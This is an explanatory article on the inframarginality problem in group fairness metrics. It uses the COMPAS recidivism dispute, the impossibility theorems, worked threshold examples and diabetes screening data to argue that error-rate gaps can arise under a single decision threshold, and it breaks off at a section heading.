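# The inframarginality problem in group fairness metrics

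## Risk scores, thresholds and group error rates

Group fairness metrics compare a decision rule's results across groups, such as how often it wrongly marks members of each group as dangerous. Researchers, journalists and legislators use them to look for discrimination in courts, banks and hospitals. The inframarginality problem is that these metrics average over everyone in a group, including people whose cases were clear-cut, so they can differ between two groups that faced the same standard. Economists encountered the problem long ago in studies of human decisions. It entered the debate about algorithms through a dispute over a score that US courts were using to predict reoffending.

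### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions, is a set of scores that the company Northpointe derived from 137 questions. Defendants answer some of the questions, and the rest are answered from criminal records. Race is not one of the questions. The score for general reoffending runs from 1 to 10, and Broward County, Florida, used it mainly in deciding whether to release or detain people before trial.

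ProPublica's May 2016 investigation, *Machine Bias*, compared the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in the county in 2013 and 2014 with their records of new charges over the next two years. Of the Black defendants who did not reoffend, 44.9% had been labeled "higher risk", compared with 23.5% of the white defendants who did not reoffend. Among defendants who did reoffend, 47.7% of white defendants had been labeled low risk, compared with 28.0% of Black defendants. ProPublica concluded that the software was biased against Black people.

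The developer's reply, equivant's *Response to ProPublica* (equivant is the brand that now carries Northpointe's products), "unequivocally rejects" that conclusion. It argued that the scores predicted equally well for both groups, so a label meant about the same thing for each. ProPublica's own figures partly support this. Among defendants with a higher-risk label, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants went on to reoffend.

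The two sides used the same records and largely agreed on the numbers, but they disagreed about which ones matter.

### Risk, thresholds and risk distributions

The *risk* of an outcome is its probability given a stated set of recorded features, written r(x) = Pr(Y = 1 | X = x). Here Y is the outcome (1 if it occurs, 0 if it does not) and X stands for the features on record, such as age and number of earlier arrests. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2022), in *Fairness and Machine Learning*, compare this function to a lookup table that gives, for each combination of features, how often the outcome occurs among people who share them. If the record holds only height and weight, then the diabetes risk of someone 1.76 metres tall who weighs 68 kilograms is the share of people of that height and weight who have diabetes. Add age to the record and the same person moves to a different row, usually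 with a different number in it. (Whether any of these numbers belongs to the person, and not just to the row, is a matter of dispute.)

A score estimates risk, but it need not be a probability. For example, a COMPAS score of 7 does not mean a 70% chance of reoffending.

The *threshold* is the level of risk above which the decision changes, for example from release to detention. A *single-threshold rule* applies the same threshold to every person, whatever their group. The *margin* is the set of people whose risk is at or very near the threshold. If the threshold is 25%, a defendant at 24% or 26% is at the margin, and a small change in the threshold could change the decision in their case. A defendant at 3% or 80% is far from the margin.

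A group's *risk distribution* is the share of its members at each level of risk, and its *base rate* is the share for whom the outcome occurs. The base rate equals the mean of the risk distribution. If half of a group has a risk of 20% and the other half a risk of 60%, the outcome will occur for 40% of the group. A group in which everyone has a risk of 40% has the same base rate but a very different risk distribution.

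Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, point out that the shape of a risk distribution around its mean depends on which features are recorded. Informative features spread people out towards 0 and 1, while uninformative ones leave nearly everybody close to the average. The mean is the group's base rate whichever features are used, so two groups with different base rates must have different risk distributions.

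### The metrics

All but one of the common metrics are calculated from a small table that compares decisions with outcomes. The counts below are from ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the technical companion to its investigation. "Flagged" means a score of 5 or more, which covers Northpointe's medium and high bands. "Rearrested" means a new arrest within two years, excluding traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date.

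| | Black, not flagged | Black, flagged | White, not flagged | White, flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not rearrested | 990 | 805 | 1,139 | 349 |
| Rearrested | 532 | 1,369 | 461 | 505 |

The bottom row gives the base rates, with 1,901 of 3,696 Black defendants (51%) and 966 of 2,454 white defendants (39%) rearrested. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) re-examined defendants' screening dates and found an important data error in the two-year files, so these rates describe ProPublica's dataset better than they describe the county.

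The *false positive rate* is the share flagged among people for whom the outcome does not occur. It is 45% for Black defendants (805 of 1,795) and 23% for white defendants (349 of 1,488). "Positive" means only that a person was flagged, which in medical screening can be a benefit. The *false negative rate* is the share not flagged among people for whom the outcome does occur. It is 28% for Black defendants and 48% for white defendants. *Error-rate parity* requires one or both of these rates to be equal across groups.

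*Precision* is the share of flagged people for whom the outcome occurs. Here it is 63% for Black defendants (1,369 of 2,174) and 59% for white defendants (505 of 854). An error rate is instead calculated among people with the same outcome. This roughly matches the view of a defendant who stayed out of trouble and wants to know how likely such people were to be flagged. Precision matches the position of a judge, who has the score but doesn't yet know the outcome. Northpointe's defence rested on precision, and ProPublica's charge rested on error rates.

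*Demographic parity* requires the same share of each group to be flagged, regardless of outcomes. COMPAS does not meet this requirement at this threshold, where it flags 59% of Black defendants and 35% of white ones, but hardly anyone in the dispute pressed this objection. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, calls the criterion hard to justify in recidivism prediction but well suited to settings such as hiring or admissions.

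ProPublica set the cut between 4 and 5 because Northpointe's guide for practitioners said that medium and high scores draw more interest from supervision agencies than low ones. Some critics thought the cut was too low. The choice matters little, since Chouldechova also found a considerable gap in error rates at a cut of 7.

*Calibration* can't be calculated from the table, because it concerns the whole scale of scores rather than a single threshold. A score is calibrated if people given the same score have the outcome equally often, whatever their group. (A stricter definition also requires the score to be a true probability, so that 30% of the people scored 0.3 have the outcome. Barocas and colleagues show that a score meeting the looser definition can be made to meet the stricter one just by relabelling its values.) Chouldechova found COMPAS approximately calibrated between Black and white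 defendants. ProPublica was less satisfied, because in its survival analysis high-scoring white defendants were 3.61 times as likely to reoffend as low-scoring ones, while the ratio for Black defendants was 2.99. That difference fell just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. COMPAS is much more clearly miscalibrated between men and women. Corbett-Davies and Goel show, with data from the same county, that women with a score of 7 reoffend about as often as men with a score of 5.

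These criteria often go by other names. Statistical parity and independence usually mean demographic parity. Equalized odds, separation and error rate balance mean parity in both error rates, and sufficiency is close to calibration.

### What the impossibility theorems prove

Two mathematical results, worked out at about the same time, show that in general no score can satisfy both sides of the dispute.

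Chouldechova's result concerns precision and the two error rates at a given cut. Write p for a group's base rate. The share of the group that is both flagged and rearrested is p × (1 − false negative rate). For each such person there are (1 − precision) / precision people who carry a flag and are not rearrested. Multiplying the two gives the share of the group wrongly flagged, and dividing by 1 − p, the share not rearrested, gives the false positive rate:

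$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{precision}}{\text{precision}}\cdot(1-\text{FNR})$$

This relationship is an arithmetic identity, so it holds for any table of decisions and outcomes. If two groups have the same precision but different base rates p, their false positive and false negative rates cannot both be equal. For example, with the base rates from the COMPAS table, a tool with a precision of 61% and a false negative rate of 35% in both groups would have false positive rates of about 44% for Black defendants and 27% for white defendants. Building the tool more carefully would not remove that gap while precision and the false negative rate stayed equal across the groups.

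In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) analyze the scores directly, without applying a threshold. They consider calibration within each group, in the stricter sense, and two "balance" conditions that generalize equal error rates. The balance conditions require both groups to have the same average score among people for whom the outcome occurs, and the same average score among people for whom it does not. Kleinberg et al. prove that all three conditions can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect.

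Let a be the average score of people for whom the outcome occurs and b the average score of everyone else, and suppose a and b are the same in every group. The average score in a group with base rate p is then pa + (1 − p)b, and calibration makes that average equal to p. The equation p = pa + (1 − p)b has only one solution for p unless prediction is perfect (a = 1 and b = 0), so two groups with different base rates cannot both satisfy it. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that if the three conditions (calibration, equal a and equal b) nearly hold, base rates must be nearly equal or prediction nearly perfect.

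Neither theorem establishes which criterion to use. Kleinberg and colleagues expressly decline to recommend one, and they add that their result applies to human decision-makers as much as to algorithms. According to *Fairness criteria through the lens of directed acyclic graphical models* (2019), the proofs turned the disagreement between ProPublica and Northpointe from a statistical one into a philosophical one. That seems correct, if incomplete. When two measures conflict and both capture something desirable, somebody has to decide which to give up.

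### A different objection

The inframarginality objection, which does not start from that conflict, is that a gap in error rates may not be evidence of unfairness.

The name comes from economics, where an *inframarginal statistic* is a group average that includes people far from the threshold. False positive rates, false negative rates and flagging rates are all inframarginal statistics. When risk distributions differ, a single-threshold rule will generally produce different error rates because a different share of each group lies above the threshold. The gap is then evidence about how risk is distributed in the two groups, but it may not be evidence about how anyone was treated.

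The inframarginality problem is distinct from the impossibility theorems, although both involve differences between groups and both came to prominence through COMPAS. Two groups with the same base rate can still have different error rates at one threshold if one group's risks are more spread out than the other's. The theorems do not rule out parity in that case, but the inframarginality objection applies in full. Conversely, someone who thinks that error rates are an excellent guide to fairness must still accept the theorems, which show only that equalizing error rates when base rates differ means giving up some other fairness criterion.

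The objection also applies to Northpointe's argument. Precision is an average over everyone flagged, including people far above the threshold, so it is also an inframarginal statistic, and similar precision in the two groups does not prove that both were held to the same standard. Corbett-Davies and Goel therefore treat both sides as making versions of the same mistake. In their reading, the theorems mainly establish that several flawed criteria are incompatible with one another, which matters less than a conflict between sound criteria would.

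In an expanded version of the same paper, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues mention a 2019 Idaho bill that would have required pretrial risk assessment tools to have equal error rates across groups. The bill did not pass. If it had, a court that applied a single threshold to groups with different risk distributions could have broken the law.

A group's error rates depend on its risk distribution as well as on the threshold its members face. Comparing two groups' error rates therefore does not show whether the groups faced the same threshold, even if the rates are equal.

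The arithmetic behind this is not in serious doubt, but people disagree about whether to judge fairness by the threshold, or whether a group that bears more of the wrongful detentions has a complaint even when everyone faced the same threshold. They also disagree about whether a defendant who never reoffended had a "60% risk" in any sense that could justify the flag. There is a statistical dispute about whether researchers can ever detect unequal thresholds from records of decisions and outcomes, and a factual one about whether differences in measured risk reflect what people do or whom the police arrest. Depending on the answers, a court that finds a gap like Broward County's might move its thresholds, collect better data, or keep the rule and change what happens to the people it flags.

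## How one threshold for everyone produces unequal error rates

Written as formulas, the false positive rate and precision show exactly where a group's risk distribution comes in and where the threshold does.

### The formulas

Let f(r) be the density of a group's risk distribution, so that f(r) dr is the share of the group whose risk lies between r and r + dr. By the definition of risk, the outcome will occur for a fraction r of these people and will not occur for the other 1 − r. People at this level who do not have the outcome therefore make up (1 − r)f(r) dr of the group. Adding these shares over every level above the threshold t gives the people wrongly flagged. Adding them over all levels gives everyone for whom the outcome does not occur. The false positive rate is the first total divided by the second:

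$$\text{FPR}(t)=\frac{\int_t^1 (1-r)\,f(r)\,dr}{\int_0^1 (1-r)\,f(r)\,dr}$$

The denominator is one minus the base rate. The false negative rate has the same form, with r in place of 1 − r and the numerator running from 0 to t. Precision is also a ratio of two integrals:

$$\text{precision}(t)=\frac{\int_t^1 r\,f(r)\,dr}{\int_t^1 f(r)\,dr}$$

This is the average risk of the people above the threshold.

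The risk distribution f appears in all four integrals, while the threshold t appears only as a lower limit of integration. Two groups with the same t and different f will therefore ordinarily get different values from both formulas. The same is true of every other metric in the table of decisions and outcomes because the risk distribution and the threshold together determine the whole table, as Corbett-Davies and colleagues note in the 2018 version of their paper.

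In the first formula, raising t by a small amount dt removes (1 − t)f(t) dt from the numerator, so the effect on the false positive rate is proportional to the number of people at the margin. If very few people are near the threshold, a court could raise or lower it considerably and barely change the rate.

### Two groups, one threshold

Suppose a court handles two groups of 1,000 people each and flags everyone whose risk is above 50%. Each person has one of four risk levels. The table shows how many people are at each level and for how many of them the outcome would occur, on average.

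| Risk | Group A: people | A: outcome occurs | A: does not occur | Group B: people | B: outcome occurs | B: does not occur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 400 | 40 | 360 | 600 | 60 | 540 |
| 40% | 200 | 80 | 120 | 200 | 80 | 120 |
| 60% | 200 | 120 | 80 | 150 | 90 | 60 |
| 90% | 200 | 180 | 20 | 50 | 45 | 5 |
| All | 1,000 | 420 | 580 | 1,000 | 275 | 725 |

The court flags the people in the 60% and 90% rows, which includes 400 people in group A. Of the 580 people in group A who would not have had the outcome, the court wrongly flags 100, a false positive rate of 17.2%. In group B it wrongly flags 65 of 725, or 9.0%. The false negative rates are 28.6% for A (120 of 420) and 50.9% for B (140 of 275), and precision is 75% for A and 67.5% for B.

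In this example, a person at 60% risk is flagged and a person at 40% is not, whichever group they belong to. A's false positive rate is nearly twice B's because more of A's members are above the threshold and because A has fewer people without the outcome, which makes the rate's denominator smaller.

The COMPAS data from Broward County show the same pattern. Black defendants had a higher base rate, a higher false positive rate, a lower false negative rate and slightly higher precision than white defendants. A single threshold is enough to produce that combination, although this doesn't establish that it did.

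Corbett-Davies and colleagues tested how general the pattern is by computing precision and the false positive rate for a family of smooth risk distributions, varying the base rate and how well the recorded features predict the outcome. At a fixed threshold, both metrics rise with the base rate, and the false positive rate is especially sensitive to it. A group's high false positive rate may therefore result from a lower threshold or only from a higher base rate. Low precision may likewise result from a lower threshold or a lower base rate.

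COVID-19 testing provides an example for precision. If "flagged" means "tested for COVID-19", then precision is the positivity rate, the share of tests that come back positive. *Assessing racial inequality in COVID-19 testing with Bayesian threshold tests* (2020) reports higher positivity rates among non-white patients in six US states. There are two possible explanations, and the positivity rate can't settle which is right. Doctors may have tested these patients only when they were more likely to be ill, which would be a higher threshold and a form of neglect. But infection was also much more common in the Black population than in the white population, and if more Black patients were at high risk, one threshold for everybody would also have produced a higher positivity rate among the Black patients tested.

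### Changing the rate without changing anyone's treatment

If 500 people at 10% risk join group A, the court flags none of them and treats everyone else as before. The group still has 100 wrongly flagged people, but the number for whom the outcome does not occur rises from 580 to 1,030. A's false positive rate therefore falls from 17.2% to 9.7%, close to B's 9.0%.

Precision stays at 75% because it depends only on people above the threshold. The false negative rate rises from 28.6% to 36.2%, because the outcome occurs for 50 of the newcomers on average and none of them are flagged. Depending on which of the three metrics they tracked, an observer could conclude that the court had become fairer to group A, less accurate about it, or neither, even though its conduct had not changed.

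Corbett-Davies and colleagues give a hypothetical example of a policy that lowers the false positive rate for Black defendants while arguably harming Black communities. Prosecutors start enforcing minor drug laws in a way that falls mostly on Black people, and courts release the newly arrested defendants before trial because their risk of violent reoffending is low. The rate falls because the number of Black defendants wrongly detained stays the same while the number who would not have reoffended goes up. The same arithmetic would apply to any change in who comes before a court.

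The group with the higher base rate does not always have the higher false positive rate. If A gains 700 people at 10% risk instead of 500, its base rate is 28.8%, still above B's 27.5%, but its false positive rate drops to 8.3%, below B's.

A change in the court's records can also change the error rates, even if the people and the threshold stay the same. If the records showed only that A's members belonged to A, each would have a risk of 42%, the group's base rate. The court would flag none of them, so the false positive rate would be zero and the false negative rate would be 100%.

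Corbett-Davies and colleagues tried a gradual version of this with the Broward County data. They estimated each defendant's risk of rearrest for a violent offense and used the AUC to measure how well the estimates worked. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen person who is rearrested has a higher estimated risk than a randomly chosen person who is not. (Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.) The AUC was 0.76 for Black defendants and 0.75 for white defendants, so the estimates were about equally informative for both groups. But at a threshold of 25%, the false positive rate was much higher for Black defendants.

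They then made the estimates for Black defendants worse on purpose. They merged low-risk and high-risk defendants into larger and larger blocks, and gave everyone in a block its average risk. About 21% of Black defendants were rearrested for a violent offense, so the merging pulled estimates towards a value below the threshold, and fewer people stood above it. The false positive rates of the two groups became equal when the AUC for Black defendants had fallen to 0.57, barely better than guessing. The Black defendants still above the threshold at that point were not the riskiest ones. This experiment is good evidence against reading a high false positive rate as a sign that the data on a group are poor. (With a threshold below 21%, the merging would have pushed the rate up instead.)

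### Equal rates from unequal standards

Error rates can also be equal when the court does not apply one threshold to everyone. In the original groups, suppose the court also flags 100 of the 200 people in group B whose risk is 40%. Sixty of them would not have had the outcome, so the court now wrongly flags 125 people in B out of 725. In A it wrongly flags 100 out of 580. Both rates are 5/29, or 17.2%.

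An audit would now find equal false positive rates, even though the court is harsher with group B. Half of B's members at 40% risk are flagged, while none of A's are. Before the change, when everyone faced the same threshold, the same audit would have found that A's false positive rate was almost double B's.

The court could reach parity by relaxing its standard for A instead. Leaving 120 of A's 200 people at 60% risk unflagged would reduce the number wrongly flagged in A from 100 to 52. A's false positive rate would then be 52/580, exactly equal to B's original 65/725. On average, the outcome would occur for 72 of those 120 people. Again, the rates would match only because people with the same risk got different decisions depending on their group.

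In the example, nobody has a risk between 40% and 60%. A court that used a threshold of 41% for group A and 59% for group B would therefore flag the same people as a court that used 50% for both, and every metric would be the same.

That last case depends on a convenient gap in the distributions, but smooth distributions can be just as misleading. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (2016) gives a hypothetical example in which police officers search drivers for contraband. In one situation, the share of drivers searched and the share of searches that find contraband both suggest discrimination against a "red" group of drivers. In a second situation, each group has the same two shares as in the first, but officers search blue drivers when the chance of finding contraband exceeds 25%, and red drivers only when it exceeds 30%. The officers are now discriminating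 against blue drivers, although both shares still suggest discrimination against red drivers.

### Diabetes screening

Corbett-Davies and colleagues show the mechanism in real medical data. They estimated each person's risk of diabetes from age, body mass index and race, using a sample of about 15,000 US adults aged 18 to 70 from the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey, collected between 2011 and 2018. Diabetes rates were 11% among Asian Americans and 9% among white Americans.

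The threshold is 1.5%, which earlier medical researchers had suggested for patients of every race, based on recommendations from a US task force on preventive care. It is low because the burden of a blood test is small compared with the benefit of treating diabetes early. At this threshold, doctors would screen 81% of Asian Americans and 69% of white Americans, which violates demographic parity. Among people without diabetes, they would screen 79% of Asian Americans and 67% of white Americans, so the false positive rates are also unequal. Each group's false positive rate is close to its overall screening rate because about nine in ten people in each group do not have diabetes.

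Here the base rates differ by two percentage points and the false positive rates by twelve. The gap in false positive rates depends on how much of each group lies above 1.5%, which is hard to infer from the averages of 9% and 11% because both are far above that threshold. Two other groups with the same base rates but differently shaped distributions could have a much smaller gap, or one in the opposite direction.

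Doctors could screen 75% of each group by raising the threshold to 2.2% for Asian Americans and lowering it to 1% for white Americans. Roughly 6% of Asian Americans, those with risks between 1.5% and 2.2%, would then lose a test that the original guideline recommends. About 6% of white Americans, those with risks between 1% and 1.5%, would gain a test that it does not recommend. Corbett-Davies and colleagues count these changes as harm to members of both groups, which is part of their case for a single threshold. Equalizing the false positive rates would also require different thresholds.

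This example isolates the statistical point better than COMPAS does, because a blood test can establish who has diabetes, while an arrest record is a less direct measure of who committed a crime. It also shows how awkward the word "false" can be, since the Asian Americans in the 79% turned out not to need the test, but their estimated risk at the time was high enough to justify it.

### Theorem 9

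In Theorem 9, Corbett-Davies and colleagues establish how rare equal rates are under one threshold. They assume that each decision affects only the person concerned, and that the costs and benefits are the same for everyone. The best policy is then to flag everybody above some risk t, the point at which the expected benefit of flagging a person begins to exceed the expected cost. If t is strictly between 0 and 1, then for almost every collection of group risk distributions that have densities, no such best policy satisfies demographic parity or equalizes false positive rates.

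"Almost every" has a technical meaning. A point picked at random from a square has zero chance of lying exactly on the diagonal, even though the diagonal contains infinitely many points, so almost every point in the square is off the diagonal. The same idea applies to distributions. When there are only m possible combinations of features and outcomes, a distribution is a list of m probabilities that add up to 1, and the set of all such lists is a geometric shape (a triangle if m is 3). A statement is true of almost every distribution if the exceptions have zero volume in that shape.

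Densities on the interval from 0 to 1 form an infinite-dimensional space, which has no ordinary notion of volume, so the proof uses an established substitute. A set of exceptions counts as negligible, or "shy", if there is some direction in which to nudge distributions so that, from any starting point, the nudges that land in the set have a total length of zero.

Most of the work in the proof is finding a suitable direction, and the one it uses resembles the 500 extra people in group A. Take two groups that make up shares p₀ and p₁ of the population, and let e₀ and e₁ be the shares of the population that belong to each group and lie above the threshold. Add an amount β of people to the first group, spread evenly over the risks below t, and remove the same amount from the second group. Nobody above the threshold is affected. The shares flagged in the two groups become

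$$\frac{e_0}{p_0+\beta}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{e_1}{p_1-\beta}$$

and these are equal only when

$$\beta=\frac{e_0p_1-e_1p_0}{e_0+e_1}$$

So among all possible sizes of the nudge, exactly one gives demographic parity. A single point on a line has zero length, and the distributions that satisfy parity are therefore negligible in the required sense. For false positive rates the proof repeats the calculation with each person weighted by 1 − r, and again parity occurs at exactly one value of β. (The published version appears to contain a small slip. The average of 1 − r among the added people is 1 − t/2, where the paper has t/2. This changes the value of β but not the conclusion.)

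The two-group example behaves the same way. Lowering A's false positive rate to B's would require adding about 594.9 people at 10% risk to A. No whole number of people makes the two rates exactly equal, because adding 594 leaves A's rate slightly above B's and adding 595 puts it slightly below.

### What the theorem does not show

Theorem 9 concerns exact equality, not the size of any gap. A difference of a thousandth of a percentage point violates parity just as a difference of twenty points does. Most people who want similar error rates would be content with approximate parity, and the "almost every" result does not hold for that standard because the distributions that satisfy it take up volume. In the example, adding any number of people from 471 to 750 would put A's false positive rate within one percentage point of B's.

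Corbett-Davies and colleagues note that some researchers allow a tolerance, and say that the spirit of their critique still applies. They may well be right, but the evidence has to come from cases with large gaps, such as diabetes screening, rather than from the theorem.

"Almost every" refers to the space of possible risk distributions, and real groups are not random draws from that space. Two groups with identical risk distributions would be among the negligible exceptions and would have equal error rates at every threshold. Corbett-Davies and colleagues argue separately that groups defined by something like race will generally differ in many social and economic respects, and so in their risks. This empirical claim is plausible, but how much the groups differ has to be measured in each case.

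The requirement that the distributions have densities also matters, because it guarantees that nobody is exactly at the threshold. Flagging and not flagging someone at the threshold are equally good, so the decision-maker could choose between them to make the rates match. If the best threshold in the two-group example were 40% rather than 50%, flagging 100 of B's members at 40% risk would be no worse in expectation than not flagging them, and a best policy with equal false positive rates would exist. An appendix to the paper constructs a case of this kind for a related theorem, with half the population exactly at the cutoff, in which parity survives small changes to the distribution. The exception can matter in practice because scores with only a few levels can put many people at one value.

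### How large the gaps are

A newer result does put a number on the gaps, though not on the false positive rate by itself. Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, derive a minimum that applies to every decision rule, including rules with a separate threshold for each group. Take the difference between two groups in the share flagged, and add the difference in false positive rates or in false negative rates, whichever is larger. For either group, the sum is at least

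$$|p_a-p_b|\cdot|\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}|$$

where p_a and p_b are the base rates and TPR, the true positive rate, is one minus the false negative rate. The second factor measures how well the decisions separate people who have the outcome from people who don't. The more informative the decisions and the further apart the base rates, the more inequality of one kind or the other has to remain.

For groups A and B, the minimum is about 8 percentage points, and the actual sum under the 50% threshold is 42. With ProPublica's COMPAS counts, the minimum is about 3.5 points and the actual sum is 45. So if any rule is allowed, the difference in base rates alone forces only a small part of the COMPAS gaps. Rules with equal error rates reach the minimum exactly, but they generally need separate thresholds and often some random decisions. How large the gap must be under a single threshold depends on the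 shapes of the risk distributions, and no general formula can leave them out.

Reweighting can show how much of an observed gap comes from the shapes of the groups' risk distributions. In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) note that even the best possible predictor will generally perform differently across groups whose data differ. They propose reweighting the whole population to match a given group's score distribution, then comparing the predictor's performance on the two. If the score is the best available prediction for each group, the difference should vanish. For example, reweighting group A to have B's numbers at each level of risk would give A a false positive rate of exactly 9.0%.

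The method mostly worked as expected in simulations, but results on US census data were more mixed. Pfohl and colleagues trained models to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 and whether they have public health insurance. When the insurance model did not use race or ethnicity, people with the same score had different outcome rates in nearly all the racial and ethnic groups, so differences in the distribution of scores could not completely explain the performance gaps. The miscalibration appeared minor, but part of the gaps came from the model rather than the population.

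Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that a poor score can pass the test, because a score that ignores most of the useful information about a group may still be calibrated. If the court had known only that A's members belonged to A, it would have given all of them a score of 42%, and 42% of them would have had the outcome. That score would pass, even though the court could not use it to distinguish between them.

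## The case for judging fairness at the threshold

If error rates depend on both a group's risk distribution and the threshold its members face, one response is to judge the threshold directly. Corbett-Davies and colleagues defend this response by arguing that a threshold reflects how a decision-maker weighs the harm of flagging someone needlessly against the harm of failing to flag someone who should be flagged. If two groups face different thresholds for no good reason, the interests of one group count for less.

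### Where the threshold comes from

A decision about one person can turn out in four ways, each with a benefit b or a cost c.

| | Outcome does not occur | Outcome occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Not flagged | benefit b₀₀ | cost c₀₁ |
| Flagged | cost c₁₀ | benefit b₁₁ |

For a person whose risk is r, the expected values of the two decisions are

$$u(\text{not flag})=b_{00}(1-r)-c_{01}\,r\qquad\text{and}\qquad u(\text{flag})=b_{11}\,r-c_{10}(1-r)$$

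As r rises, the first value falls and the second climbs. Flagging becomes the better choice where they cross, at

$$t=\frac{b_{00}+c_{10}}{b_{00}+c_{10}+b_{11}+c_{01}}$$

The numerator is the total loss from flagging someone who would not have had the outcome. The other two terms in the denominator together give the loss from failing to flag someone who would have had it. The threshold is 50% if the two losses are equal and higher if needless flagging is the worse mistake.

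The pretrial case is simpler. Detention has a cost, c_det, whatever the defendant would have done, and it prevents a crime only if the defendant would have committed one. Call the benefit of preventing that crime b_crime. Release brings neither the cost nor the benefit, so b₀₀ and c₀₁ are zero. The cost of a needless detention, c₁₀, is c_det, and the value of a useful one, b₁₁, is b_crime − c_det. Putting these into the formula gives

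$$t=\frac{c_{\text{det}}}{b_{\text{crime}}}$$

If preventing a crime does twice as much good as a detention does harm, the court should detain people whose risk is at least 50%. If it does four times as much good, the threshold is 25%.

Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, derives the same formula but treats it as only one way to set a threshold. Detaining someone needlessly may violate that person's rights as well as harm them, and philosophers have not settled how to weigh a risk of violating rights against a risk of crime. Long's argument relies only on the weaker claim that a decision-maker has to set some threshold, and that their choice depends on how bad they think each mistake is.

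### One standard for equally risky people

The formula contains no term for a person's group, so if the costs and benefits are the same for everyone, the best threshold is too.

Suppose a court detains a defendant whose risk is 20% and releases a defendant from another group whose risk is 30%. If it swapped the two decisions, it would detain the same number of people, and the expected number of crimes would fall by 0.1. Corbett-Davies and colleagues point out that a court using any other kind of rule could switch to a single threshold, detain fewer people and prevent just as much crime. The extra detentions therefore serve no purpose the court could cite to justify them.

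They connect this to the economist Gary Becker's 1957 account of "taste-based" discrimination, in which an employer gives up profit to avoid dealing with members of some group. Becker explicitly included employers who were not hostile but merely ignorant of how productive the people they avoided were. (His idea also led to an outcome-based test for discrimination, which has its own problems.) Economists distinguish taste-based discrimination from statistical discrimination, in which someone uses group membership to pursue an unprejudiced goal, as when car insurers charge men more because men have more accidents. A court with a lower threshold for one group resembles Becker's employer because, whatever its motives, it gives up some safety or liberty to treat that group more harshly.

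The legal parallel is disparate impact, the US doctrine that a practice can be illegal because of its effects alone. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court considered a company that required a high school diploma for promotion, which drastically limited how many Black employees were eligible. The Court found that the diploma had little to do with job performance, so the disparity was unjustified, whatever the company's motives. If the diploma had been necessary for the job, the same disparity would have been legal. Corbett-Davies and colleagues apply this reasoning to detention decisions, arguing that a disparity between groups is justified when it results from a well-chosen single threshold but not when it results from unequal thresholds.

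This is a good account of what "unjustified" could mean, but it applies to bail mostly by analogy. Disparate impact law comes largely from federal statutes on matters such as employment and housing. The constitutional guarantee of equal protection, which binds all government bodies, prohibits discriminatory purpose rather than disparate impact.

Equal protection law also makes it suspect for a government to base decisions on race or sex, and the single-threshold rule can require exactly that. The rule compares people by risk, so it needs the best available estimate of risk, which may depend on group membership. Because COMPAS overstates women's risk in Broward County, a court that detained everyone with a score of 6 or more would detain some women while releasing men who were just as risky. Such a court appears to use one threshold but in effect uses two. Wisconsin has adopted separate risk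 tools for men and women, and in *State v. Loomis* (2016) the state's Supreme Court accepted the practice because it improved accuracy. (The defendant had objected on due process grounds, so the court did not rule on equal protection.)

*Designing Equitable Algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) measures the effect of leaving race out of diabetes screening. Its race-blind model gives a 30-year-old Asian patient with a body mass index of 21.5 a risk of about 1.15%, below the screening threshold of 1.5%, although close to 2% of Asian patients with that score have diabetes. Overall, nearly 14% of Asian patients would miss a test that should benefit them, and about 9% of white patients would get one that does them more harm than good. The paper acknowledges that using race could encourage the belief that races differ innately, which is a serious reason to leave it out anyway.

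A decision-maker can also abuse a single threshold by choosing which information the risk scores use. Suppose a bank wants to avoid lending to Black applicants, and Black and white applicants from the same neighborhood default equally often. The bank could score everyone by neighborhood alone, ignoring income and credit history, and apply one cutoff. The scores would be calibrated, but the bank would refuse creditworthy Black applicants who live in high-default areas. Corbett-Davies and colleagues compare this to redlining, the illegal practice of denying loans to whole neighborhoods. They count it as taste-based discrimination because the bank gives up profitable loans. In their view, a single threshold is fair only if the risk estimates use the relevant information available.

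### What equal error rates would cost in Broward County

In the Broward County data, 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants were rearrested for a violent offense. The 2018 version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* assumes that the best threshold is 25%, meaning that society would detain four people to prevent one violent crime.

Black defendants have the higher false positive rate at that threshold, and equalizing the rates with the smallest loss requires a threshold of 31% for Black defendants and 17% for white defendants. (The paper prints these two numbers in reverse, which must be a slip, because a lower threshold for Black defendants would widen the gap, and the paper then describes the threshold for white defendants as too strict.) Demographic parity would require almost the same thresholds, 31% and 16%.

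Under these thresholds, the court would detain a white defendant with a 20% risk and release a Black defendant with a 30% risk. If a detention does 1 unit of harm and a violent crime does 4, detaining the white defendant does 1 unit of harm and prevents an expected 0.8. Releasing the Black defendant avoids 1 unit of harm and allows an expected 1.2. Each decision adds a net 0.2 units of harm.

The separate thresholds harm white defendants with risks between 17% and 25%, whom the court now detains for too little benefit. The court also releases Black defendants with risks between 25% and 31%, which harms the victims of the crimes that some of them commit. Corbett-Davies and colleagues expect most of those victims to be Black, because most victims of violent crime know the offender and most violent crime occurs between people of the same race. They conclude that returning to the 25% threshold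 would benefit both groups. This is true of each community as a whole, but a Black defendant with a risk of 28% would be worse off.

Diabetes screening avoids that complication because its benefits and drawbacks fall mostly on the patient. At a threshold of 1.5%, Chohlas-Wood and colleagues find a false negative rate of 1.7% for white patients and less than 0.1% for Asian patients. Thresholds of 0.9% for white patients and 2.5% for Asian patients would bring both rates to 0.7%. As with equal screening rates, doctors would make the wrong decision for some patients in both groups, and more Asian patients with diabetes would go undiagnosed.

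### What the argument assumes

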